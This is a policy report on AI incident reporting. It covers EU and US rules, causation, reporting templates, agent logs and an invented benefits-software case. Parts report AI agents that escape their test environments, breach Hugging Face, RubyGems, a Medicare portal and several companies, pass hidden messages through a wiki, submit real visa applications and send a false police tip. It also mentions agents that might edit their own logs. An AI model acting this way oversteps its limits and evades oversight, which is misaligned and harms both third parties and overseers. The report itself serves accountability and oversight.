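The date of release is therefore a poor boundary for incident reports. It made sense when a test could affect only the company that ran it. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no part in the tests that affected them, and it made no difference to them whether the model was on sale.

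### What the harm thresholds missed

When the law does not clearly require a report, companies decide for themselves whether to file one, and OpenAI's decisions are hard to explain by severity alone. It reported the Hugging Face breach, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that it also filed a report about a dormant German wiki. OpenAI's agents had occupied the wiki for two months, posting about 18,000 times and using it to pass messages to each other. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that the wiki case does not obviously fit any of the Act's four harms.

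But OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The same article says OpenAI did not report the wiki case either, but the Commission's confirmation is better evidence.

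Outsiders often learned of these events late or by accident.

| Event | How outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents occupy a German wiki | Researchers found it | OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before the company confirmed it |
| OpenAI agents use or attack RubyGems | Researchers published an account | About four months after the event |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI emailed a general public inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
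| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Google confirmed it when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | Nearly two months |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic told the police | More than two months after the tip |

Fischer and Presta describe the Medicare and Gemini cases, and add that OpenAI later apologised to Australia for waiting until it had finished its own investigation.

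These cases are strong evidence that a threshold based on harm misses failures of control. Models repeatedly escaped the environments where companies had put them, and it is not clear that any law required a report of any of these escapes. Whether someone gets hurt after an escape depends largely on which systems the model reaches. A model that reaches a hospital's systems may be no more capable and no worse controlled than one that reaches a website full of datasets.

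The cases cannot show how common such failures are, because the public knows only about those that somebody found and disclosed. They also do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careless than their competitors. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing old transcripts, and a company that never did such a review could have had similar incidents without finding any to disclose. None of the cases involved a death, so they provide little evidence of how well the existing rules would work after a disaster.

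It is also unclear whether a lower threshold would have prevented any of the incidents. The best evidence that it might have is that OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted Anthropic's review, which Anthropic published nine days later and urged other companies to copy. But this is one example, and both companies acted voluntarily.

### How governments responded

The Trump administration reacted to the visa applications within a day. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional". But as Curi and colleagues point out, the task force did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

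The statement did not define an incident either. Read literally, it would require a company to tell the White House every time a user tricked a chatbot into swearing. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

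A much better definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The paper defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee the agent. The definition applies whether the agent was in development, under evaluation or in use, and whether or not anyone outside the company was affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

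This definition works well for the year's cases. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. OpenAI's September case would probably be either an incident or a near miss, depending on what the model did with its internet access. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, since the agent is then following somebody's instructions. Those cases also need reporting, but they need different fixes.

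The definition's weak point is again the word "significant". The limits on a task can be implicit, so an office assistant that edits the wrong file might qualify. The agencies leave a common scale of severity to future work and meanwhile advise each company to set its own. Their practices include notifying the government, the affected parties and the public, but all of this is voluntary. Michael's process could combine the agencies' definition with the White House's demand, which has no definition of its own.

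Other governments have moved more slowly towards a shared system. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Such alerts might have helped Australia learn of the Medicare incident sooner. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the text sets no deadlines. The United States and Google, whose model had broken into three companies, did not sign.

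## Harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace

The Hugging Face breach took place over a single weekend, had a known victim and left a record of what the models did. Many harms from AI are much harder to trace or count. It may be impossible to prove that a chatbot caused the death of somebody who had talked to it for months. If a chatbot gives slightly bad advice to thousands of people, it is unclear whether that is one incident, thousands or none. The AI Act, the American state laws and the OECD's vocabulary all leave these questions open.

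### The European Commission's test for causation

Under the AI Act, a serious incident must lead "directly or indirectly" to harm. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission proposes that an incident or malfunction is the cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. If triage software rates a terminally ill patient as low risk and he dies that night instead of three months later, the error presumably counts as the cause, because without it he would not have died that night.

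An AI system can also cause harm by influencing a person's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The provider still has to report this, because the system led the doctor to make the mistake.

The Commission's test would count only harm that arises when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, which leaves out harm from unexpected uses or unexpected user errors. This exception makes sense for deciding who should pay compensation, but much less sense for deciding what to report. If a clinic used CV-screening software to choose patients for surgery, the provider could hardly have planned for it, but the authority would still want to know because other clinics might be doing the same.

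### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and hobbies and later told it about his suicidal thoughts, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, offered to help him write a suicide note and drew him away from the people who could have supported him, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

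OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (filing quoted in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Even if both accounts are true, the Commission's test would not settle the case. A teenager who was already at risk might have lived if the chatbot had responded differently, but nobody can know. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* makes the same point about incidents in general. It may be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, because the question is counterfactual.

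A duty to report can apply before the cause is certain, though. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to report a death as soon as it suspects a link to the system. If that rule had applied to ChatGPT, 200 flagged messages would surely have been enough to require a report once OpenAI learned of the death, and the company could have explained its doubts in it.

OpenAI would probably have relied on the exception for unexpected use. In court it cited "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Its lawyers said that Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI's argument is a poor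 reason not to report, however a court rules on it. A company that flags mentions of suicide expects some users to mention it, and developers routinely test whether users can talk a model past its safeguards.

The parents' complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and not a glitch. That argument may help them in court, but it makes the death harder to classify as an incident under the Commission's draft. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a chatbot that works as designed has not deviated. OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines, so a failure to do that could still count as a malfunction. It would be simpler for the final guidance to say that harmful design can also count as an incident.

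### Other lawsuits against OpenAI

Causation is easier to check in a case about medication. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The chat log should contain ChatGPT's advice, and doctors can judge whether following it was likely to be fatal.

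In a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Any role ChatGPT played is harder to check in this case because the harm came through another person's deliberate crime.

The OECD's monitor, which relies on language models, handles disputed causes inconsistently. *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), its entry on Adam Raine, labels the case an "AI incident" on the ground that ChatGPT's answers "directly contributed to the harm", which is the point in dispute. The monitor also labels each press article separately. It withheld the incident label from one Japanese article because nobody had established that ChatGPT caused the harm, but gave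 the label to another Japanese report on the same court filing and treated OpenAI's denial as irrelevant.

The OECD's separate framework for reporting incidents already offers a better option. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it lets the person reporting say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. A company could then report that its chatbot may have contributed to a death without conceding that it caused the death.

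For now, the public learns about many of these harms from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after a similar one from Florida in June. An advocacy group had already helped to bring a dozen private suits and filed four more that week. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). In June, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). But a private suit usually requires a family to find the chat logs and a lawyer to take the case, so the number of suits is a poor measure of the number of deaths.

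### Whether any reporting duty covers a chatbot

Most incident-reporting duties do not cover a chatbot like ChatGPT. A general chatbot normally isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not apply. The three American state laws would not normally cover a suicide either. Even sixty separate suicides would not count as a catastrophe, because the casualty threshold applies to a single incident.

The EU's duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk is the most likely to apply, because signatories of the Code of Practice must report deaths even if their models led to them only indirectly. Adam Raine died before this duty took effect in August 2025.

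It is unclear whether the location of a later death affects whether it must be reported. Unlike Article 73, the duty for general-purpose models doesn't refer to where an incident happens, so a death in California might count. It is also unclear how strong the link between the model and the death must be, because the Commission wrote its causation test only for high-risk systems. Chatbots need their own test, and it should not exempt "unexpected" use.

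### When one incident ends and the next begins

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the open problems of incident governance. They ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. They also ask how to count harm that one model causes across many people or separate deployments.

The editors of the AI Incident Database faced these problems with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors* points out that nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory parts entered the process. The end date is just as unclear, because many children went into foster care and the harm to their families continued. The database records the scandal as one incident, although counting each family separately would also be reasonable.

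Official forms have the same problem with dates. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date but doesn't define "end date". A provider could give the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and the two may be years apart.

Press coverage also affects the count. An AI-generated fake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own entry because it received enough coverage by itself, while a whole Russian disinformation campaign may have only one entry. Reports on car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another, so a single entry covers more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

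Some harm may not be visible in any individual case. One entry concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to identify a particular viewer who was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious.

Suppose one version of a chatbot gives 1,000 people the wrong deadline for a housing benefit, and each of them loses €50. The AI Incident Database would probably record one incident. Under the OECD's definition, each loss could be an incident, or all of them could form a single "series of events". The EU would probably count none, because €50 is not serious harm to anyone's property. A company that logs every error would appear to have 1,000 times as many incidents as a rival that logs the same fault once.

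### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

A problem can be large without a single identifiable event. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so 0.15% of users was more than 1.2 million people.

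| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

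The numbers of people can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warns of false positives, which matter a lot when a condition is rare. If 1,500 people in a million are at risk, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag about 1,485 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about four in ten flags would be wrong.

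More importantly, these figures count people in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been distressed without it, and some may have found help because of it. The most useful figure would be how many people received a bad answer. OpenAI said its updates had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. If ChatGPT answered even one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people badly, 1,200 people would receive a bad answer every week.

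No reporting rule triggered by an event would capture this, because OpenAI would rarely learn what happened to those 1,200 people afterwards, and most of them would probably suffer no harm serious enough to report.

### Rate thresholds, periodic reports and grouping by cause

One remedy is to require a report when the share of users or messages affected passes a set level. This would catch a widespread problem even if no single case were serious, but the result depends heavily on which of the two the rule counts. With a threshold of 0.1%, OpenAI would have to report suicidal signs if the rule counted users, but not if it counted messages. A company whose detector misses cases is also less likely to have to report. And the number of people harmed can grow while the rate falls. If a chatbot's failure rate halves while its number of users triples, it fails 50% more people.

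Outsiders cannot calculate good rates of failure per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, compared incidents with usage and found that usage was rising substantially faster. That suggests failures per use are falling, but the paper claims only a general direction, and its data are poor. The incident count mixed actual harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies had blocked, and the usage measure mixed user numbers, the volume of text processed and spending.

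Periodic reports need no threshold, because the company publishes the same figures on a fixed schedule whether or not they look bad. Arnold and Llerena have proposed periodic summaries of lesser incidents, and the same approach would work for rates. OpenAI has shown that a company can produce such figures, but it chose the categories itself and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. A regulator should therefore set the definitions and ask for the number of people, the rate and the detector's error rate. A company that changes its method should also recalculate its previous figures.

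California will soon have a limited version of this. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots that may be broad enough to cover ChatGPT, requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports start in July 2027. The counts will be hard to interpret on their own, because a rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or better detection.

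Grouping by cause works better for faults that recur. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. Each variant's number follows the incident's, so AIID:101.37 would be variant 37 of incident 101 in the AI Incident Database. The 1,000 people with the wrong deadline would become one incident with 999 variants, which preserves both counts without requiring editors to investigate every case. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to link each new report to similar incidents already in the database.

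The drawback is that somebody has to know the cause. Two cars of the same model can brake suddenly for different reasons, and press reports may describe both crashes in the same words. The developer is better able to tell them apart because it has the logs, but it would still have to decide whether an error that persists after an update is part of the old incident or a new one. Grouping by cause also helps little with the people in OpenAI's figures, because their distress has many different causes.

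Periodic reports are the best place to start for chatbots. They don't require anyone to agree on what caused each person's distress, and after a year or two they would give regulators a baseline for setting a threshold. Deaths would still need individual reports, because a quarterly percentage can't show what went wrong in a particular conversation.

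## What an incident report should say

A report on a single failure can be a short alert that prompts an authority to investigate, or a full record that researchers can compare with other cases. An alert has to arrive quickly, so much of it will be guesswork. A record is of little use unless it is accurate and every company fills in the same fields.

### An alert or a full record

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends much more detailed reports, with attached documents that describe the system, the model and the training data, because public databases rely mainly on news reports and rarely contain such detail.

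Sidhu and colleagues attribute differences like these to a lack of consensus on what reports are for. They also mention a third purpose, finding patterns, such as whether models without a certain safeguard are involved in harmful incidents unusually often.

Reporting in stages avoids much of the disagreement, because a report can begin as an alert and later serve as a record. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), allows for an initial report, follow-ups and a final report. In each report before the last, the provider gives the expected date of the next one. The provider can also close a case as "non-reportable" if it explains why. This option is useful because a company that can later withdraw a report has less reason to wait until it is certain.

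Reporting in stages works less well when no authority will follow up with the person reporting. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's framework, which is designed so that anyone can report an incident. A nurse who reports a faulty triage system will probably fill in one form and never return to it. Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for the public, covering the incident, the system and the circumstances, which seems about right.

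It is harder to decide how much a first report should say about the cause. The Commission's draft has one text box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports. A busy engineer might just type "system error". The OECD's framework has tick boxes, which make answers easier to compare but may tempt people to guess.

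The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is the best at separating what happened from why. It has one field for what the system did, with an instruction to leave out explanations, and another for suspected causes. The description then stays useful even if the company's first theory is wrong.

### Five sets of fields

The Commission published a second form, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The table uses the items in that commitment.

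| Field | EU form, high-risk systems | EU form, general-purpose models | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end, detection, and when the provider learned that it had to report | Start and end, or best approximations | First known occurrence | First and last known incidents | Start, detection and end |
| System and version | Registration number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | Model involved | Name and version | Documents on the system, model and training data | Name, version, release date and type, for each system involved |
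| Setting and autonomy | Intended purpose; whether the operator was a professional | Chain of events | Industry, business function, scale of use, four levels of autonomy | Purpose, sector, location | Intended and actual use, autonomy, connected tools |
| Affected people | Estimated number of users | Victim or affected group | Groups such as children or workers; number affected | Users and non-users; size of the exposed population | Number of users and number of non-users |
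| Severity | Kind of harm, with no grade | Resulting harm | Five grades, from hazard to disaster | Seven factors, with no scale | Harm types and economic damage |
| Cause | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report | Root cause, including inputs and failed safeguards | Six possible links between system and incident | Technical and other factors | Suspected factors, technical and non-technical |
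| Safeguards and corrective action | Actions so far, further investigations, review of the risk assessment | Response so far or planned; advice to authorities | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing, remediation | Existing safeguards; response | Known limitations and existing safeguards |

The European Commission's form for high-risk systems is meant to harmonise what providers send to authorities, according to its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*. The form was probably adapted from one for medical devices. It has fields for the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability" and for catalogue and batch numbers. These fields suit a hospital scanner, but cloud-based CV-screening software has no batch number, and a setting that no field covers can change its behaviour.

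The form's list of harms includes "All other reportable incidents", although the AI Act has no other kind. The list has no box for a widespread infringement, which has one of the shortest reporting deadlines, so an authority might not notice that a report is urgent. The field for the "date and time" of detection has room only for a date.

The form should keep its section on who first reported the problem, because automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

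The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the system are optional. A report could therefore meet the framework's requirements even if readers can't tell which product failed or when.

Perset and colleagues kept most criteria optional to make reporting easier, though authorities can make more of them mandatory. But requiring a date and accepting "unknown" as an answer would be just as easy. The rule on supporting material is harder to defend, since a nurse may see a dangerous error and have no document to upload.

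The way Perset and colleagues chose the criteria explains some of this. They started with 88 criteria from four existing resources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal on product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 more to fill gaps. This method favours facts that existing collections already record, and two of those collections depend on public documents.

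### What the forms handle badly

The European Commission's form does not define an incident's end date. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the date the system returned to normal functioning. That definition is clear, but a family that lost its benefits may wait months for the money after the software works again. A form should have two end dates, one for the fault and one for the harm, and allow "continuing" for either.

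The field for the "estimated number of users affected" is worse, because the people an AI system harms are often not its users. If CV-screening software wrongly rejects 40 applicants, a provider that read the field literally could enter one user, the recruiter. The Commission probably meant everybody affected, and it could fix the problem by replacing "users" with "people". Separating users from non-users, as Dixon and Frase and Sidhu et al. do, would be even better.

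Most of the forms also have no way to show how certain an answer is. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark dates, the number of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Pittaras and McGregor did something similar earlier, attaching "known" or "potential" to each label they give an incident's technical causes.

These marks would be more useful with definitions. A company could reasonably call an entry "known" if it can point to a record that an investigator could check. An estimate should include a range and the method used to produce it.

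Reporting forms are also weak on incidents that involve several AI systems. The Commission's form has room to identify one system. The OECD's framework has a checkbox for interactions between multiple systems and a short text field. Only the template by Sidhu and colleagues repeats the main fields for every system involved. Reporters using it also state which system contributed most.

The OECD's framework relies on the person reporting an incident to choose its severity grade. A company has a reason to choose a low grade, while an angry customer may choose a high one. It would be better if companies reported the facts and the authority assigned the grade.

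Dixon and Frase list useful facts for this purpose, although they leave the scale to later work. Two of their seven factors are easy to overlook. "Remediability" is whether the people affected can get back to where they were. "Optionality" is whether they could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output. A lost payment usually scores well on remediability, because an office can repay it, but badly on optionality.

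### What agents add

A model's name and version explain very little about an incident in which an AI agent acted on its own for several hours. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw on methods for studying human error and sort the possible causes into three groups. Sidhu and colleagues give examples of each:

- **System factors:** the training data and learning methods.
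- **Contextual factors:** the tools the agent could use, or a prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads.
- **Cognitive errors:** for example, misinterpreting a request.

Any of three causes could explain the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted in 2026. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing forms whatever the obstacle. The test gave it access to the live internet. The model may also have thought the real website was an acceptable substitute when the practice copy failed to load. The fix would be to change the training in the first case, block the website in the second, and write clearer instructions in the third. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the prompt, a list of the model's tools and permissions, and a log of its actions in order.

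A company should not put all of this in the report, because prompts and browsing histories can contain passwords, medical details and other people's messages. Ezell and his co-authors therefore distinguish what a report should include from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

For an agent, the report itself could be fairly short. It could summarise the task, list the agent's tools and permissions, and identify the first action that went outside the task. It should also state who holds the logs and when they are due for deletion. The company would keep the rest:

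- the full prompt, including any standing instructions from the developer or deployer;
- every use of a tool, with the time and the result;
- the model version and settings, and any change to the task or permissions during the run;
- the agent's stored memory and written reasoning;
- copies of the web pages and files that the agent read.

The last item matters because a web page with a hostile instruction can change or disappear the next day. The written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, since a model's account of its own behaviour may be misleading. Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to store logs in a form that reveals tampering. This would help with the kind of agent covered by SB 53's deception clause, which might edit the log.

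Often no single company has all the evidence. The developer may hold the model's reasoning, the deployer the instructions, and a third firm the logs of a tool. Systems with several agents are even harder to investigate, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that current memory systems for agents may not support an investigation well. OpenAI's models passed results to each other on an improvised message board before the Hugging Face breach, so the log of one copy would have recorded only part of what happened.

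### Preserving the evidence

A company that fixes a dangerous fault immediately may destroy evidence, so Article 73 bars providers from making changes that could obscure the cause until they have told the authorities. In its draft guidance, the European Commission considers whether a change affects components directly involved in the incident, and whether it removes data, for instance by disabling a monitoring tool. Software updates, hardware replacements and new configurations all count as changes.

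Under a strict reading of this rule, a provider must inform the authorities before installing a patch, even while people are still being harmed. It doesn't have to wait for their permission, so it can send a short alert in the morning and install the patch in the afternoon. The need to patch quickly is one of the best arguments for keeping the first report short.

The provider should also save a working copy of the faulty version before replacing it, so that investigators can rerun it. This is easy for a firm that runs its own software, but a firm that built its product on another company's model may not be able to do it, because the other company decides when to retire old versions. The final guidance should cover this case.

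Evidence can also disappear through routine deletion. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. The AI Act requires automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but many harms take longer to come to light. A duty to preserve logs should therefore start with the first credible complaint, not the first report to an authority.

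### An invented case

Suppose a national benefits office buys software in 2028, after the EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI have taken effect. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists some uses that control access to essential public services as high-risk.

The software checks claimants against employment records and automatically stops payments to people who seem to have gone back to work. After an update to version 4.2, it matches people by surname and date of birth if an ID number is missing. It then mistakes people with common surnames for strangers who have jobs. A second company's email agent answers questions from claimants and assures many of them that the decision was correct.

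On 24 April, an advice charity tells the office about 11 people who have lost their income by mistake. The office tells the software's provider the same day. The provider sends an initial report on 28 April and a final one on 14 July.

| Field | Initial report, 28 April | Final report, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 April, the date of the update (estimated) | 5 April, the first wrongful stop (known) |
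| Detection | 24 April, the charity's call (known) | 18 April, a caseworker's email to the provider's helpdesk (known) |
| End of the fault | 27 April, when the office turned off automatic stops (known) | The same (known) |
| End of the harm | Continuing (known); end date unknown | 30 June for 2,668 claimants, when they had received their arrears (known); continuing for 72 whom the office cannot trace (known) |
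| Systems involved | Matching software, version 4.2 (known); role of the email agent unknown | Matching software as the main cause (known); email agent as a contributor (known) |
| Autonomy | Stopped payments without a caseworker's approval (known) | The same (known) |
| Users affected | 140 caseworkers (known) | The same (known) |
| Non-users affected | 2,300 claimants (estimated); family members unknown | 2,740 claimants (known); 2,100 partners and children (estimated) |
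| Severity | Lost income (known); amount and effects on health and housing unknown | €1.7 million in late payments (known); 40 eviction notices (estimated); one hospital admission (known), link to the incident unknown |
| Unequal treatment | 9 of the first 11 people have surnames common in one ethnic minority (known); wider pattern unknown | Members of that minority were six times as likely to lose payments wrongly (estimated) |
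| Cause | Matching by name and date of birth (estimated) | The same (known); the provider had not tested records without ID numbers (known) |
| Corrective action | Automatic stops turned off (known); date of repair unknown | New version installed on 19 May (known); caseworkers now approve every stop (known) |

The figure of 2,300 claimants is an estimate from a sample. The office checked 90 of the 6,900 payments that the software had stopped and found that 30, or one in three, had been stopped wrongly. Because the sample was so small, the true number could easily have been anywhere from about 1,600 to 3,000. The initial report should give that range, since an authority that saw only "2,300" might mistake the estimate for an exact count.

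A "known" entry can also be wrong, as the detection date was here. The provider honestly believed that it first heard of the problem on 24 April, then found an email that its helpdesk had ignored for six days. The final report should show both the old date and the new one, because the delay inside the company also needs fixing. Such a delay could also make a company miss its deadline, although in this case the first report was still within 15 days of the email.

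The Commission's draft form would lose some of this information. The provider could enter 140 users and mention the claimants only in the text box. The form would have no proper place for the email agent, which probably discouraged people from appealing. The provider would have to choose one end date, and if it chose 27 April, the dates would not show that 72 people were still without their money.

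Some entries can stay unknown in the final report. For example, nobody may ever establish whether the stress of losing an income put one claimant in hospital. The provider should still record the hospital stay and say that the cause is uncertain, rather than leave it out because the link is unproven.

### Who may read the reports

In the benefits case, the report would go to the national market surveillance authority, which would notify the European Commission and, because the incident involves discrimination, the bodies that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance also briefly mentions an alert system for authorities in other countries.

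The Commission gives public trust as one of its reasons for requiring reports, but its draft guidance contains no plan to publish them. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Publishing summaries would still be possible, but the draft does not require it.

The American states also give the public little. In California, for example, the public will see only the anonymised annual summaries.

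The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national reporting hub that would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public. It would allow confidential reports and let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems.

The OECD plans to take reports through its public incident monitor, but Perset and colleagues do not specify which of the 29 answers readers would see. Somebody needs to decide this before the service opens, because the answers include the submitter's email address and steps to reproduce the incident, which an attacker could follow.

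The European Commission's form for high-risk systems may slightly ease companies' fear of lawsuits, because it states that a company that files it is not concluding that the system failed or caused the incident. But this protects companies less than a safe harbour would, and a claimant's lawyer could still try to use the facts in the report. Marking entries as estimates would also help a little, since the company would then face less legal risk if a figure proved wrong.

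Far more people could learn from a final report if the authority published a summary. In the benefits case, the summary could name the software and its version, explain the matching error and the fix, and give the number of people affected. It would leave out claimants' names, the logs and anything that would help an attacker. Other benefits offices could then check whether they run the same version.

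If the report removed the provider's name, as NASA does with pilots' names, those offices wouldn't know which product to check. Naming providers could make them more reluctant to report, but this report is mandatory, and 2,740 claimants already know that something went wrong. The Commission's form has no field for whether anyone has explained to the claimants what happened.

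## What operational information should be shared

In the invented benefits case, the software wrongly stopped payments to 2,740 people. It had stopped about 6,900 payments in all, so it was wrong about 40% of the time. If it had stopped 500,000 payments and made the same number of errors, its error rate would have been about half a percent. The European Commission's draft form has no field for the number of decisions a system makes, so an authority would have to get the total some other way.

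Operational information covers who uses a system, where and for what, how well it works, and how companies change and monitor it. Companies could publish much of this on a regular schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Equal incidents, unequal use

Suppose two chatbots each give dangerous advice about medicines 60 times in three months. One is used by hospital staff, who ask it only about medicines, and the other is a general chatbot for the public.

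| Conversations | Incidents | Number of conversations | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant, all | 60 | 3 million | 20 |
| General chatbot, all | 60 | 300 million | 0.2 |
| General chatbot, about medicines | 60 | 1.5 million | 40 |
| General chatbot, about medicines, in Portuguese | 48 | 300,000 | 160 |
| General chatbot, about medicines, in other languages | 12 | 1.2 million | 10 |

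In conversations about medicines, the general chatbot gets doses wrong at twice the hospital assistant's rate. It looks a hundred times safer when errors are measured against total use, because most people use it for homework and emails, which don't involve doses. The last two rows show that its errors are mostly in Portuguese, and that it does better than the hospital assistant in other languages.

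A regulator who saw only the first two rows would probably take no action on the general chatbot. One who saw the third might restrict all its medical advice. With the whole table, the regulator could tell the company to fix just the Portuguese answers.

Incident rates can be calculated for each category only if the company sorts incidents and conversations in the same way. If it records incidents by language but usage by country, nobody can calculate the rate for a given language or country.

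The rates also depend on what share of its failures each company finds. If hospital staff catch half of their assistant's errors and the other company catches a tenth of its chatbot's, the true totals are 120 and 600. Outsiders therefore need to know something about how each company looks for failures.

### What researchers want companies to share

Stein and colleagues suggest data that governments could start requesting, and give a use and a drawback for each.

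| Information | What it could show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How common AI applications are and how fast use is growing | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by sector | Whether critical sectors rely too heavily on AI or on a few suppliers | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Use by region | How local economies change as people adopt AI | The same |
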